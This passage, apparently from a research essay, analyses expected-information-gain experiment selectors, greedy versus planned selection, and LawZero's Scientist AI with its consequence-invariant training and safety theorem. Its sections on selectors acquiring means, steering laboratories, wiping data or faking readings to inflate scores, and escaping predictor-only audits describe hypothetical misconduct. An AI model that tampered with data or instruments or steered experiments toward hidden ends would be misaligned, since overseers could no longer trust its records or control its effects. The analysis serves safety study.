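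This works well if the sensors have diminishing returns, or submodularity, meaning that each one adds less the more sensors there already are. Information has this property whenever the results are independent given θ, so that someone who knew θ would learn nothing about one reading from another. In its outcome form, EIG is the uncertainty about a reading minus the uncertainty that would remain if θ were known. Seeing one reading can't, on average, increase the uncertainty about another, and it doesn't change the uncertainty that would remain if θ were known. The other reading's EIG therefore can't rise on average, which is why A fell from 0.53 to 0.21 bits.

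Because of diminishing returns, k picks by the one-step method always gain at least 63% of the information from the best possible set of k sensors. Let OPT be the information from that best set, and let G be what the method has gained so far. Adding the whole best set now would bring the total to at least OPT, so its k sensors would together add at least OPT − G. Since returns diminish, at least one of them would add at least 1/k of that by itself, and the method picks something at least as good. Each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT, so after k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of OPT. That is 25% for two sensors and 35% for ten, and it never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%.

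The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces this result to George Nemhauser and colleagues in 1978, and notes that no other fast algorithm can improve on the guarantee in general. It adds that the guarantee rises toward 100% if the sensors barely overlap. If their errors are correlated, information may no longer have diminishing returns, and the guarantee falls by an amount that depends on how badly that property fails.

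In this setting, a selector that looks only one step ahead still gains most of the information that a planner would. It behaves roughly as if it were maximizing total information over the whole campaign, even though it would never choose a smaller gain now to get a larger one later.

### What changes when results come in one at a time

Unlike the bridge engineers, the experiment loop receives each result before it selects the next experiment. This usually helps, but it means the proof no longer applies.

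Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, showed that the 63% guarantee carries over to this case if the expected benefit of each test never rises as results come in, whatever the results are. EIG can violate this condition even in the two-theory example. If A comes out positive and then negative, the second result raises the value of another run from 0.21 bits back to 0.53. The benefit falls on average but can rise after a surprising result, so the adaptive proof does not apply.

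Golovin and Krause also show that without their condition, under standard assumptions about computation, the best guarantee any fast method could offer shrinks almost in proportion to the number of available choices. Kusner (2014) claimed that a looser condition was enough, but *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) refutes this with a counterexample. The one-step method repeatedly picks items worth slightly more than 1 each, while the best policy accepts an item worth exactly 1 and then earns a reward M on every later pick. M has no upper limit, so the one-step method can end up with an arbitrarily small share of the best total.

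These are worst cases over very broad classes of problems. Several results explain why one-step selection does better in practice. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, consider yes-or-no tests whose answers depend only on the target. If there is always a test with a probability of "yes" between 10% and 90%, one-step selection needs on average at most about twice as many tests as the target has bits of entropy, and no method can average fewer tests than bits. In two image datasets they examined, the available tests came much closer to an even split than this condition requires. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) finds that one-step selection is near-optimal even when repeating a test would not remove its errors, as long as the noise leaves the possible outcomes distinct enough. Otherwise, it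 fails to select informative tests.

*Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) gives conditions under which one-step selection is exactly optimal for certain problems of measuring a signal through noise, though it stresses that this is not true in general. *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (2024) studies one-step rules for uses such as computerized exams that choose each question to suit the candidate. It shows that some of these rules explore the necessary experiments automatically. It also says people use such rules because they are easy to compute, adapt to changes of task, and apply almost anywhere.

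Chattopadhyay and colleagues also cite a construction by Loveland (1985) in which one-step selection needs at least n/16 times as many tests as the best strategy, where n is the number of possible answers. With 1,600 possible answers, that is at least 100 times as many. A known upper limit on this ratio implies that it can be this large only if some answers are extremely improbable. If all 1,600 were equally likely, one-step selection would need at most about 8.4 times as many tests as the best strategy.

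### A test worth nothing that unlocks the others

Suppose a meter shows either the true value of a hidden bit or its opposite, depending on a switch inside the case. Reading the meter alone gives no information about the bit, and neither does checking the switch alone, but doing both reveals the bit.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) presents a larger version of this puzzle. It has 1,024 possible answers, all equally likely, and one hidden switch. One test reveals the switch's position. Ten more tests each reveal one binary digit of the answer, but only to someone who knows the switch's position. There are also 1,024 slow tests, each of which checks whether the answer is one particular number.

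The best plan is to check the switch and then run the ten digit tests, which gives the answer in 11 steps. One-step selection never does this because, at the start, checking the switch and running any digit test both score zero, while a slow test scores about 0.01 bits. The selector therefore runs a slow test, which almost certainly rules out just one number, and then faces the same choice again. On average it needs about 512 tests to find the answer. Its expected gain after 11 tests is 0.12 bits, compared with 10 bits for the best plan.

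The failure depends on the target. If θ included the position of the switch as well as the answer, checking the switch would yield a full bit of information and one-step selection would do well. But a broader target can also make selection less efficient. In another example from Golovin and colleagues, the only question is whether one particular hypothesis out of n is true. A single test answers it, but a selector that tries to identify the exact hypothesis may test about half of the hypotheses first.

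Their remedy is to score each test by the number of pairs of hypotheses in which it rules out at least one member, counting only pairs whose members imply different answers. In the switch puzzle, checking the switch eliminates half of the hypotheses, and so rules out at least one member of three quarters of the pairs. A selector using this score takes the preparatory step even though it looks only one test ahead. A selector can therefore prepare for later tests even if its code contains no planning.

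These puzzles were designed to make one-step selection fail. Golovin and colleagues simulated a real use, choosing which gambles to offer people to find out which economic theory described them. One-step information gain clearly beat random choice in this simulation. Their own method did better than information gain when the theories' parameters were known, and slightly worse when they were not.

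### Building an instrument

In the switch puzzle, the preparatory step changes only what the selector knows. In a laboratory it may change the world as well.

Suppose a campaign has two rounds. In each round, the selector can run an ordinary test, which gives 0.3 bits about the target, or have the laboratory build a better instrument. Building takes a whole round and gives no information. Using the finished instrument gives 1 bit. (The target is large enough that one test doesn't reduce the value of the next.)

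| Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Ordinary test | 0.6 bits |
| Ordinary test | Build | 0.3 bits |
| Build | Ordinary test | 0.3 bits |
| Build | Use the instrument | 1.0 bits |

One-step selection runs an ordinary test because the test gains 0.3 bits immediately and building the instrument gains 0. It does the same in the second round, for a total of 0.6 bits, and would never build the instrument no matter how long the campaign lasted. Planned selection compares the totals over both rounds, so it builds the instrument first and gains 1 bit.

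The chain rule holds for both selectors, since the gains in every row add up to the total. Diminishing returns no longer hold, because the result of a reading now depends on what the laboratory did earlier, even when θ is known.

This is a simple case of acquiring means for later use. The score assigns no value to the instrument itself, and the planner builds it only because it makes later experiments more informative. If the workshop closed and a supplier offered the same instrument, the planner would order it, so the planner is aiming to have the instrument by whichever route is available. The same calculation applies to computing time, money, laboratory access or anything else with the same effect on later experiments.

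Longer campaigns can justify more preparation. Ten rounds of ordinary tests yield 3 bits, so a planner would spend up to six rounds preparing, because readings in the remaining four would yield 4 bits. With a hundred rounds, it would spend up to 69 preparing.

A fixed target limits the incentive to acquire means. Suppose there are only 10 bits to learn. A planner with 20 rounds would still build the instrument, because ordinary tests would yield only 6 bits and the instrument could yield all 10. A planner with 100 rounds would get all 10 bits either way, because ordinary tests would finish in 34 rounds. If its objective doesn't reward learning sooner, it has no reason to build the instrument. The incentive is therefore strongest when ordinary tests cannot answer the question in the time available. If the target includes an endless supply of random events, the incentive never fades, because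 ordinary tests can never learn everything.

Limiting a selector to one step restricts its planning only if someone also limits how much a single experiment can include. If "build the instrument and take a reading" is listed as one candidate, it scores 1 bit and one-step selection picks it immediately. A language model that writes its proposals in prose could put a year of preparation into one candidate.

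### Experiment selection as a decision process

Researchers who want planned selection usually treat a campaign as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly. In *Optimal experimental design*, the state has a belief component, the current probabilities for θ, and a physical component, such as the position of a movable sensor. The action is the next experiment, and a transition rule specifies how the experiment and its result change both components. The reward is the information gained, possibly minus a cost. A policy assigns an experiment to every state.

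The value of a state is the total reward that the best policy can expect from there on. It satisfies an equation named after Richard Bellman:

value now = max over experiments of average (reward now + value of the next state)

The best policy can be found by working backward from the last round. In the instrument example, the last round is worth 1 to a laboratory with the instrument and 0.3 to one without it. In the round before, building the instrument gains nothing immediately but makes the last round worth 1, for a total of 0 + 1 = 1. An ordinary test is worth 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the best policy is to build the instrument. The best choice can also depend on how many rounds remain. With only one round left, a laboratory without the instrument should run an ordinary test.

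The two kinds of selector differ only in the last term of the equation, the value of the next state, which one-step selection leaves out. A designer can also choose a setting in between by multiplying future rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Building is then worth γ and testing is worth 0.3 + 0.3γ, so the selector builds only if γ is above about 0.43.

Knowledge-seeking agents are the extreme case of planned selection. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) note in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the implementation of these agents differs from an ordinary reward-seeking planner's only in the utility function. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* considers information-gathering expeditions of every length but follows longer ones less often.

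### A sensor that moves before there is anything to measure

Shen and Huan tested planned selection in a simulation with a physical state, in which a vehicle carries a chemical sensor around a square area to locate the source of a contaminant plume. They trained neural networks to choose where to move the vehicle before each reading, some to maximize the total reward of the campaign and others to maximize only the reward of the next reading. They then ran 10,000 simulated campaigns with each.

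In the first of three cases, the vehicle starts in the centre and takes two readings, but the source is still switched off during the first, so that reading is worthless wherever the vehicle goes. The corners are the most informative places for the second reading, but they are too far away to reach in one move. The one-step selector keeps the vehicle in place in the first round because moving carries a small penalty and has no immediate benefit. The planned selector moves it toward a corner in that round. In one campaign that Shen and Huan show in detail, the planned selector was behind by 0.04 after the first round and ahead by 2.94 to 2.02 after the second.

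In the second case, a growing wind carries the plume toward the top right, and there is no penalty for movement. The one-step selector goes toward the bottom left, the best place for a first reading. The planned selector gives up some of that information and heads downwind, where the second reading will be better. The third case has four readings, a penalty for movement, and two more unknowns, the strength and width of the source. In these two cases, Shen and Huan also tested a fixed route, which accounts for the whole campaign but cannot respond to results.

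| Average reward per campaign | Planned | One-step | Fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source off during first reading | 0.615 | 0.552 | not tested |
| Growing wind, free movement | 1.344 | 1.178 | 1.264 |
| Four readings, four unknowns | 3.435 | 3.057 | 2.856 |

The rewards are measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each), minus any penalty for movement. One-step selection achieved 88% to 90% of the reward that planned selection did. Someone worried about long-term steering might accept that modest loss, but the worlds are small and the vehicle can change only its own position in them. The switch puzzle shows that the loss can be far larger when a problem has steps that produce a reward only when taken together.

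The first case is also a clear example of steering, since the planned selector moves the vehicle when there is nothing to measure, solely because of where that puts it next.

### Policies trained on the whole campaign

Bellman's equation can't be solved exactly for most real experiments, because there are infinitely many possible sets of beliefs. One early approach, Huan and Marzouk's *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016), approximates the value of each state and then searches for the best experiment at each step. The planning in such a system is easy to find because separate code does it at run time.

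Later methods moved the planning into training. *Optimal experimental design* lists Foster and colleagues (2021), who trained policies using mathematical bounds on the total information, and Blau and colleagues (2022), who used reinforcement learning. Shen and Huan also trained networks to choose experiments. During training, the networks run simulated campaigns and are gradually adjusted to favor choices that lead to high total information. The trained network then takes the history of experiments and results and outputs the next experiment in a single pass. In a simple benchmark, their network chose the experiments for 10,000 campaigns in 4 seconds, while the older approach took almost seven hours and performed about equally well.

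Recent work has extended this approach. Hedman and colleagues' Step-DAD (2025) updates a trained policy partway through the campaign, using the results so far. *Sequential Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to problems in which the unknown is a whole function rather than a few numbers, with rewards either after each experiment or only at the end. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) trains a neural network on cumulative information gain, explicitly so that it accounts for the long-term effects of its choices.

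A trained policy of this kind looks much like one trained to maximize only the next gain, and it has no planning code that an inspector could find and remove. Shen and Huan's method also trains a second network to estimate how good each choice is, and the two policies differ only by a term for later rewards in that network's training formula. Removing the term makes the policy learn one-step selection instead of planning.

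A developer could include that term without meaning to. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor close to 1. The developer might define the reward as the EIG of each experiment, believing that this makes the system short-sighted, and then train the system with a standard algorithm. By the chain rule, the algorithm would then be maximizing the information from the whole campaign. Training like that of Kriz and colleagues' Twenty Questions model encourages preparatory questions only if the algorithm gives a question credit for the rewards of later ones, and the definition of the reward doesn't determine whether it does.

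### Choosing among selectors

Decisions that nobody thinks of as training can also introduce a long horizon. Suppose a company tries ten versions of its experiment selector, all described as one-step. They differ in their prompts, their approximations to EIG and how they generate candidates. The company runs each version for a year, measures how much information each campaign produced, and keeps the version that produced the most.

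If the work resembles the instrument example, a version that tends to build equipment early will learn more than the others. It may build early because of a quirk, such as an approximation that overrates new instruments. The company keeps that version anyway, bases the next ten on it, and repeats the process. No formula in the system covers anything beyond the next experiment, but the company has been selecting for performance over a year. After enough repetitions, the surviving selector may behave as if it were planning a year ahead.

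Shen and Huan's experiment is the closest evidence that this can happen. Their planned network started with random settings, got no reward for information until the end of each campaign, and does no search when choosing. Selection on campaign totals was enough to produce a network that moves the vehicle before there is anything to measure. But the training was deliberate and intensive, with 300 rounds of adjustment and 1,000 simulated campaigns per round. Comparing ten versions once a year would be much weaker selection. The versions must also differ in relevant ways. If they all computed exact one-step EIG over the same list of small experiments, they would make the same choices, apart from ties, and selection would have no differences to act on. The risk is greater for trained selectors and for language models that propose their own candidates, because their behaviour varies more and developers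 routinely tune them on overall results.

Rating selectors by their average gain per round doesn't avoid the problem. The average is the campaign total divided by the number of rounds, so it favours the same selectors. A version that built an instrument in January would have a high average from February onward, because it would have better experiments to choose from. To reward only one-step skill, the company would have to test every version on the same set of situations, none of which resulted from that version's own earlier choices, and score only the next experiment it picks in each.

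## Which part of the system carries the objective

The selectors in the last section planned ahead because of how people had coded, trained or chosen them, while the predictor only supplied probabilities. Yet the main safety argument for the Scientist AI concerns the predictor, which its designers want to have no goals and so no reason to steer anything. If a predictor without goals made the whole loop harmless, it would hardly matter whether the selector planned ahead.

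### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier has it if its training gives double weight to one class, but not if it is trained only to give accurate probabilities. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it.

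"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" claims that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most dangers of that kind. The Scientist AI it proposes is supposed to be highly intelligent and have no goals. It also has few affordances, because it can only output its best estimate of a probability.

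The same test gives different answers for the other parts of the experiment loop:

| Part | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Outputs probabilities | None, if training works as intended | High |
| Selector | Chooses experiments | Favours informative experiments | Little needed |
| Stored data | None | None | None, but holds what the loop has learned |
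| Human operators | Carry out experiments | Their own, which a protocol may override | High |

Whether the selector counts as goal-directed depends on which outcomes we compare. It ranks recovery and death equally when their probabilities match, so by that comparison it has no goal. But it ranks a furnace at 350°C above one at 20°C while the melting point is unknown, which is a preference about the state of the world. Acting on this preference takes almost no intelligence, because the predictor handles the difficult task of prediction and the selector only has to find the largest number in a list.

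The stored data matter because pursuing a goal requires memory. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent must keep track of what it is pursuing, so they make the predictor stateless: it starts afresh with each query, and the same query always gets the same answer. They also explain how someone could undo this and turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. Their own research cycle comes close to doing this. Each result goes into the dataset, the updated predictor helps to choose the next experiment, and the information score takes the place of a user's goal.

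Human operators already have all three pillars, and they can refuse to run an experiment. But if they run whatever the selector proposes, they give it their affordances. The loop then has the predictor's knowledge, the selector's preference and the operators' ability to act, even though none of its software scores high on all three pillars. The argument that a system is safe without one of the pillars applies to a complete system, so showing that the predictor lacks one doesn't establish that the loop is safe.

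### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

If developers rewarded it for long-term accuracy, even a system that only answers questions might learn to steer events by giving answers that make the world more predictable. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. LawZero, the non-profit developing the Scientist AI, describes the resulting predictor as "disinterested", meaning it has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

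In their 2026 paper on the predictor, Bengio and colleagues state the requirement in two ways. The informal version forbids any training signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause, or would cause, once people use them. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and, less obviously, saving several versions during training and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best after release. Developers may still train the predictor to answer questions about consequences, such as what would happen if a bank published a certain forecast. They can penalize it for getting the answer wrong, but not for causing a result they dislike.

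The formal version uses symmetry. Take all the possible futures and shuffle them, leaving the past alone and replacing every event with one of equal prior probability. For a fair coin that someone will toss next year, one such shuffle swaps heads with tails, along with everything that follows from each. If σ stands for the shuffle and Q for the predictor, Q is consequence-invariant when

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

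for every question y, context x and permitted shuffle σ. A predictor that secretly wanted heads, and shaded its answers to get them, would fail because swapping the labels would change its answers.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has this property. A network at the start of training almost certainly lacks it, since its random errors favour some outcomes over others. They therefore require the training process to have the property instead. The measure of error must give a predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same score, and each update must treat the two alike. They concede that this requirement is strong and hard to check by observing the system's behaviour.

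### A random walk that forecasts can push

The main example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the direction, so if the predictor announces a 60% chance of an upward step, the chance becomes 60%. The true chance always stays between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range becomes correct when the predictor publishes it, so the predictor could steer the number without ever making an error.

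To hold the number near 10, the predictor would forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Accuracy alone gives no reason to object. Symmetry does, because one permitted shuffle swaps up with down throughout the future, and so swaps position 5 with position −5. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(up from z) = 1 − Q(up from −z)

The forecasts at 5 and −5 have to add up to 100%, and the forecast at 0 has to be 50%.

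| Position | Chance of a step up when steering toward 10 | Chance of a step up when steering toward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −15 | 75% | 75% |
| −5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 15 | 25% | 25% |

Steering toward 10 breaks the rule because the forecasts at 5 and −5 add up to 150%, but steering toward 0 satisfies it at every position. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry gives no protection when it leaves the target unchanged. A predictor could also satisfy the rule by pulling positive numbers toward 10 and negative numbers toward −10, because the two pulls mirror each other.

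More symmetry gives more protection, as a second example shows. Its positions form a ring, and a random offset sets the starting point. Any position can now trade places with any other, so an invariant predictor cannot favour one of them. How much protection this gives in a realistic world depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the system's language can express them, which the paper does not analyse.

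The gap matters for experiment selection because an information score passes the same test. EIG uses only probabilities, and a permitted shuffle replaces each event with an equally probable one, so a shuffled experiment has the same EIG as the original. This generalizes the recovery-and-death result. The selector still steers the furnace, because a shuffle that preserves probabilities cannot turn a reading that depends on the theory into one that does not. The probabilities themselves single out informative states, as they do the zero point in the random walk. Bengio and colleagues apply their test only to the predictor and its training, but extending it to the selector would not reveal a preference for informative states.

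The random walk also raises the question of who decides when several forecasts would all come true. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If announcing 10% makes 10% correct and announcing 90% makes 90% correct, the system makes a decision about her company by choosing which number to give. Heitzig argues that any rule for picking among such answers is a form of discretion, which a capable system could learn to use for its own ends. He proposes that the system instead report a set of values, using a rule fixed in advance. In one version of the startup example, the answer is the full range from 10% to 90%.

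Heitzig points out that in the design of Bengio and colleagues, this choice is made by the "scaffold", the ordinary code around the predictor that decides what to release. The predictor only estimates what would follow from each possible announcement. The selector in an experiment loop is also part of the scaffold, but Heitzig's solution doesn't transfer to it, because a forecaster can report a range, while a laboratory with one furnace has to set it to one temperature.

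### What the safety theorem covers

The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a harm filter would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers at all. The theorem is a product of two quantities:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

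If the possible untrained predictors are grouped so that those in each group have about the same loss (the training measure of error), R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. As a hypothetical example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The argument that R is small is that a predictor could cause a disaster despite the filter only by underestimating danger on many separate occasions in ways that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose filter would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users before a disaster occurred. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors in neural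 networks are often related, and a single misconception about depression could cause thousands at once. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The conclusion therefore depends on the true values of R and C, which nobody can calculate in practice. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is too large, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small.

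The argument that C is small depends on consequence-invariant training. If no training signal indicates which predictors would cause harm, training can concentrate on the dangerous ones only if harm happens to correlate with something the signals do measure. This is a plausible argument about the predictor.

The theorem also deliberately excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, people who misuse an honest predictor, groups of interacting predictors, and agentic scaffolds built on top of one. The paper also sets aside the possibility that someone engineers the data collection so that even an accurate predictor leads to harm. It describes this as difficult to do on purpose and very unlikely to happen by accident.

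An EIG selector chooses data for the information they give about the target, regardless of how people will use the trained predictor, so it isn't an attacker. But its choices are systematic, so we can't treat the resulting dataset as an accident either. We can therefore conclude little about an experiment loop from the theorem, even if all the theorem's assumptions hold.

### A fixed dataset and the choice of the next one

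Bengio and colleagues consider whether a predictor might try to influence the data that people collect later. They argue that training would not reward this, because each run uses a dataset fixed in advance. Suppose two predictors fit last year's data equally well, but one gives answers that would lead the laboratory to collect data that is easier to predict next year. Both have the same loss, so training does not favour the manipulative one. Next year's observations can be added to the dataset for a later training run, but they do not affect the current one.

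This is a good answer to the question about the predictor's incentive, but it requires developers to choose between predictors without looking at the outcomes each one led to. The company in the last section, which kept whichever system learned the most in a year, would break this condition, even with the same training code, if the systems it compared used different predictors.

The reply does not address who decides what the next dataset contains. In an experiment loop, this is the selector's job:

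1. Developers train a predictor on the first dataset.
2. The selector uses its probabilities to choose an experiment.
3. The laboratory runs the experiment and adds the result, which makes a second dataset.
4. Developers train a predictor on the second dataset, and the cycle repeats.

The long-term objective is in the rule that picks the experiments, and it can be there even if every training run is perfectly consequence-invariant. In the two-round campaign described earlier, building an instrument yields no information now but allows a 1-bit reading later. The predictor honestly reports what each experiment would teach, and a planned selector has the laboratory build the instrument for the sake of the later reading. No predictor is rewarded for this. The stored data allow the objective to continue from one predictor to the next.

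Nor would the predictor's answers show any trace of this. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two experiments and y₁ and y₂ for their results. The probability of the whole record, if θ is the truth, is

p(x₁) × p(y₁ | θ, x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁, y₁) × p(y₂ | θ, x₁, y₁, x₂)

The selector chooses x₁ and x₂ using only the record, so the terms for those choices don't contain θ. They cancel in Bayes' rule, and the posterior is the same as if the same experiments had been picked at random. A loop can therefore steer heavily through its choice of experiments while its predictor stays well calibrated, and an auditor who tests only the predictor will find nothing wrong.

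The argument for the predictor's accuracy also creates a need for something like a selector. Bengio and colleagues assume that the growing dataset will eventually reveal as much about the world's causal structure as any observations could. Someone has to collect such informative data, and choosing experiments by EIG is an obvious way to do it.

One response to the broader worry about active systems is to separate the part that acts from the predictor, which has to stay honest. Any agency then belongs in the scaffold or with people, under explicit, audited criteria. The complete system may then be agentic even though the predictor is not. In an experiment loop, this puts the objective where people can find it, provided the selector is a formula and not a trained network. But an auditor could read the EIG formula without foreseeing that the system would use it to choose to heat a furnace or,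 with planning added, build an instrument. Someone still has to work out what the criterion would lead the system to do in a particular laboratory.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest that any trained component that decides when to use tools should be judged by how much it improves the predictor's fit, not by its effects on the world. This rule works for a calculation, which brings the predictor closer to the answer the existing data already imply. But a laboratory experiment changes what the data imply by acting on the world, so the rule can't separate learning from downstream effects in the same way.

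### Tampering with the sources of information

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that when a system designs experiments to test a hypothesis, people must guard against attempts to tamper with the sources of information gain.

The two-theory laboratory shows how this could happen. If the first result of experiment A were wiped before a second run, the recorded gains would total 1.06 bits on average. The laboratory would have only the second result, which provides an average of 0.53 bits, while keeping both would have provided 0.74. A selector trained to maximize the sum of the recorded scores would therefore have a reason to lose data if any of its actions could reach the data store, whereas an exact planner that maximized the information held at the end of the campaign would not.

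The system could also target the instruments. As with the delusion box, a false reading can score as well as a real one if the predictor doesn't know that the system wrote it. In both cases, the danger is that the recorded score may not reflect what anyone has learned.

The proposed remedy is to exclude such tampering from experiments and to ask about a hypothetical world in which the experiment cannot affect the AI's own computations. In that world, cutting the power to the data store has no effect on the predictor, so a plan to wipe the records earns no extra score. Bengio and colleagues expect this to prevent plans that alter the AI's code or its environment in unintended ways.

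Keeping the code outside the hypothetical world should help protect it. The environment is harder to protect, because the furnace, the cell cultures and the patients must stay inside that world for experiments to provide any information about them. The selector can therefore steer them exactly as before.

The hypothetical also removes information people need. Suppose an experiment really would overload the building's power supply and shut down the computer. A predictor that assumes the experiment can't affect its own computations would leave this out, so someone has to ask separately what would really happen. The 2025 proposal describes a similar check for ordinary answers, in which a second copy of the system estimates whether releasing an answer would do harm. Heitzig raises a related objection to questions that assume an answer has no effect. Anyone who has read the answer knows that the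 assumption is false, so the answer doesn't describe their actual situation.

A conditional probability is also mathematically undefined when its condition is impossible, because it is one probability divided by another and both are zero. Any answer would then be equally acceptable, and the designers are trying to remove that freedom. Bengio and colleagues therefore require hypothetical questions to be consistent with the data. That may be hard to arrange in a long campaign, where more and more of the data come from experiments the AI proposed.

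### From choosing experiments to averaging over theories

LawZero has since moved away from automated experiment design. The 2025 proposal included the generator that samples experiments according to their expected information gain. By that November, the programme presented in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) centred on a predictor that approximates Bayesian posteriors, and aimed to separate goals completely from understanding of the world.

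*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's 2026 overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, responds to the worry that illuminating experiments can be harmful. It says that the system it describes performs no experiments and seeks no understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories explain every past observation equally well, the system averages over both instead of looking for an experiment to tell them apart. This is close to the original idea in Bengio's earlier blog post, *AI Scientists*, which proposed an AI that neither set goals nor acted in the world.

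The change is smaller than it may appear, because the 2025 plan also had people carry out the experiments. The new design removes the software that picked them. It still has a generator, but the generator now proposes hypotheses and arguments, and its output has no effect until the neutral estimator approves it.

Fornasiere and colleagues add that a user has no way to give the system a drive to experiment. This may be true of the predictor, but a user can build a loop that selects experiments without changing the predictor. In the two-theory example, the loop needs to ask the predictor only six questions: how probable each theory is, and how probable a positive result is from each experiment under each theory. A short program can turn the answers into scores of 0.53 and 0.03 bits for the two experiments and order experiment A, which has the higher score.

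The overview's proposed limits on public access might not prevent this. Users could ask only factual questions, and could not ask how agents would behave, but all six questions are factual and none mentions an agent. Another copy of the system would block questions whose answers were likely to cause significant harm, but each of these answers might be harmless on its own. Dropping the experiment generator means that LawZero no longer plans to supply the loop ready-made, but it doesn't make the loop much harder to build.

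### What science loses without experiments

Critics of the Scientist AI object that a system that never seeks information will be worse at science and will fall behind laboratories whose AI systems do experiment. The best support for this objection comes from the study of cause and effect.

Suppose a gene and a protein are each active half the time, and their states match in 90% of cells. Under one theory the gene controls the protein, and under the other the protein controls the gene. Both theories predict the same pattern in undisturbed cells, so observing any number of them provides no information about which is right. If an experimenter switches the gene off, the protein will be active in only 10% of cells under the first theory but in 50% under the second. If the two theories are equally likely at the start, observing one cell with the gene switched off has an expected information gain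 of 0.15 bits.

A predictor that averages over the two theories would predict that switching off the gene leaves the protein active 30% of the time. This is the right answer given the available evidence, but it's wrong under both theories and won't improve without new evidence. Averaging can also cause problems when the question is about safety. If a drug is harmless according to one theory and lethal according to another, a cautious filter will keep blocking it, even if a cheap test on cell cultures could show which theory is right.

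A predictor trained only on past data can still learn about causes from experiments that other people chose, which makes the objection weaker than it sounds. Scientific records include many such interventions, including drug trials and gene-editing screens. Time order also helps, since effects don't come before their causes. Bengio and colleagues build this assumption into their causal models, and they expect the training data to include medical studies and replicated measurements. These resources aren't enough at the frontier of a field, where nobody has yet done the experiment that would distinguish the remaining theories.

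There is little evidence so far on how much a laboratory would lose by giving up automatic selection. In the tests by Igoe and colleagues described earlier, choosing by information gain had only a small advantage over asking a language model for a good experiment, but those tests offered just sixteen ready-made options each time. The advantage may be larger when the system has to search millions of molecules.

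The loss also depends on what the predictor is for. A harm filter can work without identifying the true theory, as long as it can block actions when the average risk is too high. In research, people can query the predictor and choose the experiments themselves. This is slower, but a person can reject an informative experiment because it is cruel or dangerous, and the EIG formula doesn't account for either. That benefit is lost if people come to always run whichever experiment the predictor rates as most informative, because they are then acting as the selector and restoring the loop.

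## When the most informative experiment is an extreme one

In some systems, but not all, the experiment with the highest information score is an extreme one, such as the largest permitted dose or the hottest furnace setting. This is a concern if people always run whichever experiment scores highest. A few short calculations show why systems differ.

### A stronger field gives a clearer answer

Suppose a physicist wants to know the electric charge of a particle. She applies a field of strength x and measures how far the particle's path bends. The deflection y is the charge θ times the field, plus a measurement error:

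y = θx + noise

Let the prior for θ be a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and let the noise be a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A bell curve with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πev). Before the experiment, the variance of y is τ²x² + σ², because both the charge and the error are unknown. If θ were known, only the error would remain, with variance σ². The outcome form of EIG subtracts the second entropy from the first, and the constants cancel:

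EIG(x) = ½ log₂(1 + τ²x²/σ²)

With τ and σ both equal to 1, a field of 1 gives 0.5 bits, a field of 3 gives 1.66 bits and a field of 10 gives 3.33 bits. A stronger field makes the predictions for different charges differ more, while the measurement error stays the same.

This model has no best field because each doubling of an already strong field adds about one more bit of information. The selector will therefore choose the strongest field allowed. The sign of the field x makes no difference because x appears only as a square. A field of −10 bends the path the opposite way from a field of 10 but is just as informative.

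The physicist could also take many readings in a weak field. Averaging n readings divides the error variance by n, so n readings at a field of 1 give ½ log₂(1 + n) bits, and 100 of them give as much information as a single reading at a field of 10. A selector that compares single readings will never choose this gentler method.

### Every dial at its limit

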